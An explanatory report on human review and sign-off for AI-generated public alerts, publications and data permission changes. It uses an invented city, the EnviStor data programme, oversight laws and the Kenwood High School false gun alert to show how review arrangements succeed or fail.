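# Human review and sign-off for AI alerts, publications and data permission changes in systems that serve the public

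## What staged human review is

Staged human review means running an AI system so that its outputs pass through one or more human checks before they take effect. The system may write a warning, a web page or a new rule about who can open a file, but none of these is sent, published or switched on until a named person approves it. People have supervised automatic machines for decades, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) traces the research back to aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. Today's AI systems are harder to supervise because they are more opaque and can carry out many steps on their own.

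Eastmere, an invented city on a tidal river, is the example here. Its council runs one AI system, also invented, with three jobs. It drafts flood and safety alerts from river gauges and incident logs. It publishes a weekly summary of local news for each neighbourhood. It also holds residents' records and proposes changes to who may use them.

At 02:10 the river gauge above the old bridge jumps by 40 centimetres, and the system drafts a text message telling 1,800 households in the Lower Wharf to move upstairs. The draft is complete, but it is on hold, which means it cannot take effect until someone signs it off. The duty officer reviews it by checking the gauge readings, the rainfall radar and a camera on the bridge to work out whether the river has risen or a branch has hit the sensor. She concludes that the river has risen and records under her own name that the message may go. That record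 is the sign-off, and it counts only because the council has given her the authority to make it. The software releases the message within seconds. At 03:30 it is clear that the water will reach only two streets, so she sends a correction, which is a message or action that cancels or amends an output already released.

One person does both the review and the sign-off here, but they are separate tasks. For a full evacuation, Eastmere would have an engineer check the gauge and the emergency manager sign. The council also has to decide beforehand whether to release the message, block it or pass it to someone else if the duty officer is asleep. This is called the timeout rule.

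Eastmere's system is community-facing because its outputs reach the public or a particular community, or act on data about them. The records job counts even though residents never see it at work. A high-impact output is one that can seriously affect a person's safety, liberty, rights, livelihood or privacy. The flood alert qualifies, and so does a summary of a housing dispute that lets neighbours work out which family faces eviction. The same software wrote that summary and a notice of new library hours, which is not high-impact, so a city cannot simply label one job risky and another safe. The law also requires review of some decisions.

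The council can also act on the system as a whole. A pause stops the system, or one of its functions, until someone with authority restarts it. A constraint leaves it running within tighter limits, such as fewer data sources, a smaller area or human approval of every output. If the bridge gauge keeps giving wrong readings, Eastmere might bar the system from using that gauge.

### Three acts that go wrong differently

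Holding an alert for review is itself a risk, because the alert becomes less useful with every minute of delay. Suppose a flood will reach the Lower Wharf at 02:50. A message sent at 02:20 gives people half an hour to carry children and medicines upstairs, but one sent at 03:00 is too late. Review is usually meant to catch false alarms, which are alerts with no real danger behind them. An officer who holds every doubtful draft will catch more false alarms, but will also cause some misses, where a real danger arrives without an alert, by delaying correct drafts for too long.

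Releasing a publication is usually more dangerous than delaying it. Few residents suffer if the neighbourhood summary comes out on Thursday instead of Wednesday. Once it is out, people save, quote and forward it, and search engines copy it. The council can then correct only its own page, and many people who read the original will never see the correction.

A permission change is any change in who or what may use data, which data, for what purpose or for how long. For example, Eastmere's system might ask to read the register of residents who depend on oxygen machines at home, so that it can put them first in a flood. The request is sensible, and a tired officer would grant it. But residents are not told, and unless someone sets an end date, the permission will still be in force in the spring, when the part of the system that writes neighbourhood summaries may also be able to read the register.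 Revoking access then stops further reading but does not remove data already copied into other files. Reviewing a permission is harder than reviewing an alert, because the reviewer has to imagine how the permission could be used later and cannot simply check current conditions, such as the state of the river.

### In, on and over the loop

Writers on oversight describe a person's position relative to a "loop", a term from control engineering, where sensor readings flow in and commands flow back. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) sets out the common division of these positions and how each tends to fail. Applied to Eastmere, the division looks like this.

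| Position | What the person does | If the person does nothing | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each flood alert | The alert stays on hold | Approval becomes a reflex when volume rises |
| On the loop | Watches routine road notices go out and stops a bad one | The notice goes out | Attention fades; warnings to the watcher pile up |
| Over the loop | Sets the limits for the system and audits its record each month | The system runs within the old limits | Harm to an individual comes to light late |

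The surest way to tell whether a person is in the loop or on the loop is to see what happens when they do nothing. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare a person in the loop to a gate, which the process cannot pass while it is closed, and a person on the loop to a switch, which stops the process only if someone throws it. On their account, a compulsory sign-off always puts the person in the loop, however routine it has become. Elapsed time doesn't matter either. A clerk who checks a day's outputs in one batch is still in the loop, provided that no output takes effect before the whole batch is checked.

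An approval and a veto can look alike on a screen. Suppose Eastmere's software shows the officer a draft with the buttons "send" and "stop", and sends the draft after five minutes if she presses neither. This looks like an approval, but she has only a veto. Baum and Laux point out that an influential scale of automation levels from 2000 lists approval and a time-limited veto as neighbouring steps, five and six, as though one were just slightly more automated than the other. They argue that the person's role changes in kind between the two, which seems right. A timeout rule of "release" therefore moves the officer from in the loop to on the loop when the time runs out, whatever her job description.

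Terms for human oversight are not used consistently. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission uses "over the loop" and "on the loop" interchangeably for a supervisor who can take control when something unexpected happens. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* uses "human-in-command" for the broader role of shaping how an organisation uses a system over time. Baum and Laux classify limits set in advance as "on the loop". Anyone who reads that a system has a human over the loop should check which of these the writer means.

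Most services need human reviewers in more than one position at once. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend layering these positions by stakes, with individual approval only above some threshold of value or for vulnerable people. People cannot approve every act of an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a long chain of steps by itself. IMDA, Singapore's infocommunications regulator, recommends human approval of agents at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of the human oversight.

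### Why "a person is in the loop" says little

The phrase "human in the loop" specifies a person's place in a process and almost nothing else. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare its loose use to greenwashing because it makes a product look safe without disclosing anything awkward about it. They ask what the people involved can see, when they can intervene and whether their intervention has any effect. Baum and Laux reach a similar conclusion from their definitions, under which someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgement, is fully in the loop but provides no oversight.

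The first thing to settle is what the reviewer sees, because that determines what she can check. If Eastmere's officer sees only the text of the message, she can check the spelling and the street names. If she also sees the raw gauge trace and the bridge camera, she can check the river. The system's own summary of the gauge data gives her some information about the river, but relying on it means checking the system against itself. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a human in the loop is a real safeguard only if that person can see into the process independently. They cite research on experienced programmers who oversaw coding agents and took an agent's stated plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, which is a natural shortcut but a poor check.

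Reviewers also need enough time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked people with expertise in psychology or computer science to check an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or under 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops involved only four groups of three and were designed to learn what reviewers need from a screen, so they don't measure how many errors such reviewers miss. But an organisation can do the same calculation before it promises anyone a human check. How much time is enough depends on the question. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), observes that confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether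 the driver is breaking the law.

The last matter is what the reviewer may do, in practice as well as on paper. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers could formally override the category, but according to EDPS this power meant little because they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to use it. Some local managers also discouraged or even prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. EDPS therefore wants the power to override written into the reviewer's task description (*Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, 2026).

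EDPS also borrows four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024). The person needs a means of intervening, enough information to judge the output, the freedom to act on that judgement, and intentions that fit the role. Faas and colleagues describe the third condition as self-control, so a reviewer who is exhausted or drunk fails it. A service can meet three of the conditions and still have a useless check, for example if a manager forbids an alert, well-informed and conscientious adviser to override the system.

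A weak check may be no better than none. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, can make a second review worth much less than it appears. A weak check can also put blame on the reviewer unfairly. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that give people the responsibility to prevent harm without the power to do so. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a lender whose reviewer handles some 300 proposals a day from an AI agent, about 96 seconds each in an eight-hour day with no breaks. They argue that the lender still answers for the accounts it wrongly freezes, and that the reviewer's approvals are evidence of a badly designed check. They add that no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind an agent and the agent's reviewer. A named sign-off record is valuable because it shows who decided and what they knew, but it should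 not be used to shift blame from the council to the duty officer.

### Written review points at EnviStor

EnviStor, a programme at Florida International University in Miami, stores and publishes environmental research data, with AI agents doing much of the preparation. Its *AI Governance & Data Access* defines a "review gate" as a point that holds back anything an AI system helped to make, before it can have serious or permanent effects, until one identified person deliberately releases it and the system logs that act. EnviStor has four kinds of gate. First, a named person cross-checks a dataset for completeness, standards and documentation before anyone marks it approved. Second, at publication, agents can only produce a draft, and a person must trigger the public steps, such as issuing a DOI, the permanent identifier other researchers use to cite the data. Third, a person must approve deployments,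 deletions and live database edits on shared systems before they run. Fourth, outside partners review deliverables on pages behind a login, which ties each comment and approval to a name.

EnviStor also sorts all its data into three access levels: public, private to the university's network, and restricted to named collaborators. Data moves towards publication only through the gates. Publishing a dataset there is therefore also a permission change, and the same human decision covers both.

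*Exploring Robust Multi-Agent Workflows for Environmental Data Management* (Guan, Wu and Liu, 2026) describes the agent system that runs on EnviStor, which is designed to separate capability from authority. Agents that prepare data cannot publish it, and agents that check it cannot alter it. Only a separate set of agents can publish, and they start work once the checks have passed and any required human approval is on record. Each handover between agents has four phases: prepare, validate, approve and commit. An earlier version, with a single agent and 849 datasets, lacked these boundaries, and its operators ended up inspecting intermediate results at nearly every step.

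In a later project, covering 2,452 water-monitoring stations in Florida, an agent used the wrong coordinate fields. The resulting map files were well formed but put the stations in the wrong places. A separate AI role, not a person, caught the error in a check before publication. The files were blocked before any outside user saw them, and the repair took 80 minutes. Guan and colleagues report four errors in that project that the preparing agent missed in its own work and an auditing agent caught, although both used the same underlying model. Four is a small number, and the count comes from the system's builders, but it is decent evidence for holding a draft until something other than its author has examined it. It does not show how much human sign-off adds.

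## Deciding which outputs a person must review

EnviStor's managers chose four points at which a person must release the agents' work. Any organisation that wants staged review has to make a similar choice, because nobody can check everything and some outputs aren't worth checking. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, who work on privacy and new technology at the insurance group Marsh McLennan, want a human check wherever an AI system makes decisions with financial, legal or health-related results. In an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, they say a customer-service chatbot that approves reimbursements may need one, but a chatbot that helps people find a form doesn't, since a user who lands on the wrong page can easily go to the right one. They add that constant human intervention in software that removes noise from photographs would probably introduce errors.

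Software cannot act on a phrase like "consequential decision", so the organisation has to write a trigger, a condition that puts an output on hold for review. Most triggers are based on a fixed list of actions, a risk tier or a low confidence score from the model.

### Lists, tiers and confidence scores

A fixed list names the acts that always go to a person, such as any message to more than 100 households. It is easy to audit, and a hurried manager cannot argue an item off it, but it does not cover acts its writers failed to anticipate. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, published a list of this kind in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It names 15 categories of AI use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including safety-critical functions of emergency services,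 patient diagnosis, eligibility for benefits, and the removal or hiding of protected speech.

If Eastmere were a federal agency, its flood alerts would very probably be on that list. Its neighbourhood summary would not, because the list covers taking text down but not publishing text about people. OMB partly closes such gaps with a general definition, under which a use is high-impact if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for an agency decision or action that has legal or otherwise significant effects on matters such as privacy, civil rights or safety. A summary that reveals which family faces eviction could meet that definition, but someone would have to think to apply it.

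A risk tier sorts systems or outputs by how much harm an error could do, whether anyone can undo it and who would see it. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, has four impact levels. Effects are typically reversible and brief at the lowest level, and irreversible and perpetual at the highest. Stanford University's *AI Security Framework (AISF)*, which is non-binding guidance, combines a low, moderate or high risk tier with the agent's audience. High-risk systems, and tools from outside suppliers that Stanford has not approved, need a risk assessment from the university's privacy and security offices. For everything else, the person deploying the system completes a checklist and launches it at once. A moderate-risk agent that talks to the public gets the same self-service launch as one that drafts its owner's notes, although it faces more monitoring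 afterwards.

Tiers fail when someone puts a system in the wrong one. At Stanford, the person who wants to launch a system also picks its tier, and the main deterrent to misclassifying it is discipline for inaccurate answers. A correct tier can also become outdated, so Stanford requires a system to be classified again when it gains new data, tools or users, when its underlying model changes, or after a near miss. Under that rule, Eastmere's request to read the register of residents on home oxygen would require the whole system to be classified again.

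FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, told agencies that AI support for evaluating job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact tier. ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring* explains that this depends on how OPM reads the phrase "principal basis". In OPM's view, an AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an authorised official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. Résumé screening meets this test if the official looks at the underlying record and does not rely solely on the AI's summary. Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, argues that agencies had wrongly treated every use of AI in hiring as high-impact, and that using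 AI to complement human judgement gives better results.

The OMB memorandum partly supports OPM's exemption, since it leaves out AI that plays only a minor part in a decision. But it also says that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The exemption assumes that the official's review is good, which the high-impact rules are meant to ensure. The testing, monitoring and training they require would help to show whether it is. If an AI tool ranks 400 applicants, an official who reads all 400 files saves little time, but one who reads only the top 20 lets the ranking reject the other 380. The ranking then seems to be the principal basis for those rejections.

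Agencies may also be applying the high-impact tier differently. They reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), and FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* describes substantial variation in how agencies disclose high-impact ones. Some of that variation will reflect differences in their work, such as how many benefit claims they decide.

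A confidence trigger sends an output to a person when the model's own score for it falls below a threshold. This takes little effort and directs attention to the cases that are hard for the model, but it lets through errors that score highly. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists frequent misstatement of confidence among the known unreliabilities of language models, along with fabricated answers and sensitivity to small changes in wording. Suppose Eastmere's system writes 1,000 drafts, 100 of them wrong, and only 40 of the wrong ones score below the threshold. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors she sees will stop 32, and 60 will go out unreviewed. A high score is also no help when the input is bad. If a branch jams the bridge gauge, the system may give a high score to an output based on a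 false reading.

Whichever trigger an organisation picks, something other than the model should apply it. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the company SuperAgentX AI, describes a separate rule engine that does this. The engine receives facts about each request (who is asking, for what action, on which resource, in what context) and returns a decision with obligations, which can include human approval. The same request then always gets the same answer, regardless of how confident the agent is.

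The triggers work best together. A short list covers acts that must always be reviewed, and tiers cover everything else. A low confidence score can add a review, but a high score can't remove one.

### When review is worth the delay

Review tiers depend on a judgement that review does enough good to justify the delay and effort, and a simple calculation makes that judgement explicit. The following illustrative rule uses invented numbers in arbitrary units of harm. Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, r the share of errors a reviewer catches, H the harm of releasing an error, D the loss from delaying a correct output, and k the burden of the review itself.

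If the city sends first, its expected loss is p·H. If it reviews first, some errors still get through, at a cost of p·(1−r)·H, correct outputs arrive late, at a cost of (1−p)·D, and the city pays k every time. Comparing the two gives the rule: review first if

p·r·H > (1−p)·D + k

If p = 0.1, r = 0.8, H = 100 and k = 1, the left side is 8. If delay does little harm, say D = 5, the right side is 5.5 and a person should review the output first. If D = 50, as it might for a flood alert with the water 20 minutes away, the right side is 46, so the city should send the alert without waiting for review and correct any errors quickly. The two sides are equal when D is about 7.8.

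The other values matter too. At D = 5, review is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches more than 55% of errors, so a tired officer who approves nearly everything is worse than no officer. At D = 50, review is worthwhile only if the chance of error is above about 39%. An officer who can see a branch lying against the sensor may well judge the chance to be higher, and should then hold even an urgent alert. H should be the harm left after a correction. If a quick second message would undo half the damage of a false alarm, H falls to 50 and the left side to 4, and sending first is better even at D = 5. Correcting a publication hardly lowers H, because many readers never see the correction.

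The values of p and r are hard to obtain. A city can estimate p from its record of earlier outputs of the same kind, which is a better guide than the model's confidence score. To estimate r, it needs to place known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the review queue and see whether reviewers catch them.

The rule also leaves out the harm done when reviewers block correct outputs. Suppose the officer wrongly blocks one correct alert in 20, and each blocked alert causes a loss of 100 because nobody moves upstairs. At D = 5, the right side then rises from 5.5 to about 9.8, and review is no longer worthwhile. A service that counts only the errors its reviewers caught will miss this loss.

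The rule also doesn't account for who bears the harm. Suppose the neighbourhood summary has 9,000 readers and a day's delay does 0.01 of harm to each, or 90 in total, while revealing which family faces eviction would do 300 of harm to that family. With p and r as before, the left side is 24 and the right side is 82, so the rule favours publishing without review. Most people would reject that result because it lets many trivial inconveniences outweigh a serious injury to one household. This is the best reason to keep a fixed list alongside the arithmetic. Eastmere could require review of any text about an identifiable person's housing, health or police record, whatever the calculation shows.

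### If nobody decides in time

The arithmetic holds only if a reviewer responds. If nobody does, the timeout rule can release the output, block it or escalate it to another person. The right setting depends on the action.

If the reviewer doesn't respond, the chance p that the draft is wrong stays the same. Releasing it then causes an average loss of p·H, where H is the harm from releasing a wrong output. Blocking it causes an average loss of (1−p) times the loss from a correct output never taking effect. With p = 0.1 and H = 100, release is better once that second loss exceeds about 11. Release suits a flood warning, because people can die if it isn't sent. Block suits a weekly summary, because little is lost if it appears a day late or without one item.

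Blocking is also the right default for most permission changes, because a wrongly granted permission can keep causing harm unnoticed, while a refusal usually just means someone has to ask again. It is a poor default for the oxygen register during a flood, when the request should go quickly to a second person who can grant access for that night only.

Escalation takes minutes and can fail as the first request did, since the second person may be asleep too. An escalation chain must therefore end in an automatic release or block. Eastmere might give the duty officer three minutes and the emergency manager three more. If neither answered, the software would release the flood message if a second gauge upstream had also risen, and otherwise block it and ring the river engineer. The second gauge's reading changes the estimate of p, as part of a reviewer's check would. But with a release setting,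 some messages will go out unapproved, so the council can't promise residents that a person approves every alert.

*Article 26* of the EU AI Act allows police to use AI to identify a suspect from recorded footage and request authorisation up to 48 hours afterwards. If the court or authority refuses, police must stop at once and delete the data. The article sets no deadline for a reply, so it does not settle what happens if none comes. In the United States, OMB accepts that some safety mechanisms must act immediately and that prior approval would be impracticable, but agencies must still decide how to oversee them.

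### What the law requires

Laws on human oversight rarely require a person to approve every output. The main laws in Europe and North America differ in what they cover and when a person has to step in.

| Rule | What it covers | What a person must do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | Be able to understand, override and stop the system; for remote biometric identification, two people confirm each match | Not yet applicable |
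| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions about a person made solely by automated means, with legal or similarly significant effects | Step in if the person asks, where a contract or explicit consent permits the automation | Applicable since 2018 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | High-impact AI uses by federal agencies | Oversee the use suitably; give affected people timely review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | Compliance due since April 2026 |
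| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Administrative decisions by federal departments | Make the final decision at impact levels III and IV | In force since 2019 |

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, who builds a system, and the deployer, who uses it. *Article 14* requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can monitor it, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and halt the system safely. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These rules mostly require that people be able to intervene, so a deployer could comply by having a trained officer watch the system without approving individual outputs.

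The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU lawmakers can lift that requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate. The Act also treats human review as a ground for leaving some published AI text unlabelled.

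None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and national enforcement arrangements. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. For certain systems used by public authorities, the Luxembourg industry federation gives a later final deadline of 2 August 2030 (FEDIL's *AI Act update*). A city council that buys a high-risk system should find out which date applies.

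Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is older and covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. People have a right not to be subject to such a decision if it seriously affects them, unless a contract requires it, a law authorises it or they have explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, they can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. European regulators do not count a token human click as involvement. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. That test is close to the American one of whether an AI output was a "principal basis", and it fits poorly with OPM's readiness to treat a later human review as the real decision. The Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so the current text is worth checking.

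M-25-21 applies most of its checks to the system as a whole. Before launch, someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review its impact assessment, and a named individual must sign to accept the risk. After launch, the agency must monitor the system and stop using it if it fails the minimum practices. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement in writing, including one for review, if meeting it would increase risks to safety or rights overall or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver every year and report it to OMB.

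As of July, OMB's list of 2026 memoranda included no successor to the memorandum, and OPM's August guidance still relied on it. A presidential order of September 2026 directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but according to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov*, agencies need not reissue earlier documents.

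Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making links human sign-off most directly to a system's impact level. A department assesses a system's impact before using it. At levels I and II the system may decide without direct human involvement, but at levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. The directive covers administrative decisions, such as whether someone receives a permit or benefit, but not warnings or news.

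None of these rules would require Eastmere to have a person approve a flood text, a neighbourhood summary or a routine permission change before it took effect. Stanford's framework would not either, because it sorts whole systems before launch, not individual outputs. EnviStor's gates do apply to individual outputs, and a council that wants the same protection has to write its own list of outputs that need approval.

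## Checking AI alerts before schools, police or residents act on them

A council that writes its own list of AI outputs needing approval must still decide who approves them and whether anyone else can see an alert before approval. American schools have already faced both questions, because hundreds of them use software that searches camera footage for guns. Armed police often act on these alerts, so a false alarm can endanger the person on camera.

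### Where the human check sits

Baltimore County, Maryland, bought its gun detection software in 2023 from Omnilert, a Virginia company, and by spring 2024 it was running on more than 7,000 existing cameras across the county's schools. When the software finds an object that resembles a firearm, it estimates how likely a threat is. According to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, Omnilert's monitoring staff then look at every alert above a set threshold and decide whether to forward it. Safety staff in the district's central office either validate the forwarded alert and call the police, or cancel it, in which case nobody should do anything more (Baltimore County Public Schools, *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*, 2025). Both groups look at the picture, but only the district's staff can approve a police response.

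ZeroEyes, a rival supplier, leaves the decision to its own employees. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* describes how the software labels the objects in each video frame and sends images of apparent guns to a remote operations centre. Once someone there validates an image, the system automatically alerts local police. The process reportedly takes less than five seconds, which would leave the reviewer only a few seconds to look. ZeroEyes says its staff see no live video and their screens stay blank until the software finds a gun.

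Citizen, a phone app that tells people about crime and accidents nearby, has released AI-written alerts before any employee read them. CrimeRadar, a similar app, turns police radio traffic into alerts automatically.

| | Baltimore County with Omnilert | ZeroEyes | Citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person to look | Omnilert's monitoring staff | ZeroEyes' staff | An employee, after release |
| Who signs off | The district's safety staff | ZeroEyes' staff | Nobody |
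| Who has the alert before sign-off | Principals, other school staff and some police | Nobody outside the company | The app's users |
| How an error gets fixed | A cancellation notice | A call to the school or police | An edit to the live alert |

The third row matters most for what happened at Kenwood High School.

### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, then 16, was outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County with three friends, eating Doritos and waiting for a ride home from football practice. At 7:04 pm Omnilert issued an alert that he might have a gun.

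The district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a police official who worked with the schools reviewed the alert in about two minutes and had cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported the same alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because school hours were over, the resource officer called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". The Independent's *Cops handcuff student after AI tool mistook his bag of Doritos* quotes a letter to parents in which the principal confirmed that she had reported the matter to the resource officer and that he had asked the precinct for support.

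According to the complaint in the students' later lawsuit, as reported in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), at least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. They found no weapon, and one officer remarked, "It's the Omnilert." CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* puts the alert's cancellation after the search, but the district's timeline and the complaint both put it well before the police arrived.

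Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education reported on its investigation in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner, it found that 15 people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the county police. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to zoom in. The inspector general concluded that someone zooming in on a phone screen could overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and spoken to the police, who by then had cleared the school grounds.

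The district told investigators that principals and their assistants had received in-person training on Omnilert before it went live, but it provided no attendance logs, so the investigators could not verify this. They found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had given no individual training.

The report found that the software responded to the position and movement of Allen's hand, rather than simply mistaking a crisp packet for a gun. He was holding something near his hip that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, at an angle. Omnilert's spokesperson also cited the lighting on the bag as a cause. The report found no racial bias in the system, saying that it looks at objects and does not consider a person's race. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, disagrees. He also asks whether the principal would have called the police about white students, a question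 about a person's decision that a finding about software cannot settle.

On 17 November 2026 the four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board, the principal and police officers, among others. No court has yet ruled on their claims. The complaint, quoted in Griffith's *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (2026), alleges that officials used the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". It says the software gave the alert a 90% confidence rating and Omnilert's staff reviewed an image before they forwarded it. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, the complaint also alleges that the three officials who cancelled the alert recognised a bag of crisps, and that the principal later sent a screenshot to the resource officer, who forwarded it to the police.

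The students' lawyers focus mostly on what people did with the image. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, Lon Engel says that the principal overrode the cancellation and asks whether she had the authority to do so. The suit also alleges that the responding officers had the image but did not look at it before drawing their guns. Len Kamdang, of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, told Kelleher, in *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, that "human beings allowed AI to substitute for their judgment". The students want damages and a court order barring the schools from using Omnilert until they improve training and verification.

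### Why a correct and fast review failed

The reviewers at Kenwood reached the right decision in about two minutes, but they failed to prevent the police response because the picture of the supposed gun had already gone to 15 people, one of whom could ring a police officer directly. Only the formal route to the police was on hold until the reviewers decided. By the time they did, all they could do was send a correction and hope that everyone read it.

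The district said it notified so many people for "awareness". Principals have a reason to want early notice, since they may need to move children away from a corridor. But a picture of someone who seems to have a gun strongly prompts people to act, and the system sent the principal that picture without giving her any decision to make. She reacted as many people would. Engel's word "overrode" suggests that she knew about the cancellation and rejected it, but according to the inspector general she missed it. If the inspector general is right, the design of the message deserves much of the blame.

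The alert also became more definite as people passed it on. According to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises reporting by Ars Technica, the principal told the resource officer that the object might not be a weapon, but the officers who drove to the school were responding to a person "with a weapon". Nobody passing on the alert had to check whether it was still active, and each person could assume that someone earlier had done so. The cancellation was sent to ten police recipients but did not reach the officers in the cars.

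The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, train senior school staff and police twice a year, and have staff view alerts in Omnilert's app instead of by text message, so that everyone sees the same format. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also reports the inspector general's warning that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved. The district said it would adopt the recommendations and had retrained administrators and police partners that month. It had already told administrators to take any concerns directly to one of two senior officials.

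Changing the alert would do more than training. Engel puts the county's false alarms at 12 a day, or about one every two weeks for each of its 165 schools. A principal who has seen dozens of harmless alerts, and then opens one that looks real, may not remember a procedure from last August. Once an alert is cancelled, the link in the original text message could open a page with the word "cancelled" across the image, however late someone opens it. The police call-taker could ask for the alert's number and look up its status before sending anyone. The simplest change would be to show the picture only to the people who decide, and to notify everyone else after they have decided.

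In its statement after the lawsuit, Omnilert apologised to the students and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". That rule is good for most cases but too strict, because reviewers make mistakes too. A principal in the car park may see something that a camera cannot. She needs a way to reopen a cancelled alert with the safety office that cancelled it, so that someone there can compare what she sees with what they saw. If she can see a gun herself, she should call the police at once and report what she sees, rather than repeat the software's alert.

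In 2025, Omnilert defended the system by saying it had "operated as designed", and Myriam Rogers, then the superintendent, said it did what it was supposed to do, which was to signal an alert for people to check. Both statements are fair about the software, but they leave out the 17 minutes between the cancellation and the arrival of the police.

### How many alerts are real

The inspector general also published accuracy figures, which people have interpreted differently. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required anyone to notify the police. Together, these figures imply that out of every 10,000 objects flagged, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four required notifying the police.

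The lawsuit describes this as a false positive rate of more than 99%. Matthews points out that this is an overstatement, because some of the other alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. A pupil with a realistic toy gun may need a conversation with a teacher but not a police response. Still, any plan for responding to alerts has to start from the fact that fewer than one in 100 forwarded alerts justified calling the police.

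The 90% confidence rating looks odd beside that figure. If the ratings were probabilities, nine out of ten alerts rated 90% would show a real gun. Unless such high ratings are very rare among the alerts the district receives, it is a mistake to read them as probabilities.

Few alerts are real because guns very rarely appear in view of a school camera, while phones, umbrellas and crisp packets are everywhere. Even a detector that seldom mistakes any one object for a gun will make many mistakes across thousands of cameras. Statisticians call the share of real cases among everything examined the base rate, and a low base rate also affects human review.

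Suppose the software sends a good reviewer 1,000 alerts, of which five show a real gun, and she passes 95% of the real alerts and only 2% of the false ones. These numbers are invented, though five in 1,000 is consistent with Baltimore County's figure of under 1%.

| | Real gun | False alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts from the software | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |
| Passed on by the reviewer | 4.75 | 19.9 | 24.65 |
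| Stopped by the reviewer | 0.25 | 975.1 | 975.35 |

About 25 alerts go out, and roughly four out of five are still false (4.75 of 24.65, or 19%, are real). The reviewer has raised the share of real alerts from one in 200 to about one in five, but an officer who hears that "a person has checked this" will probably assume much better odds than that.

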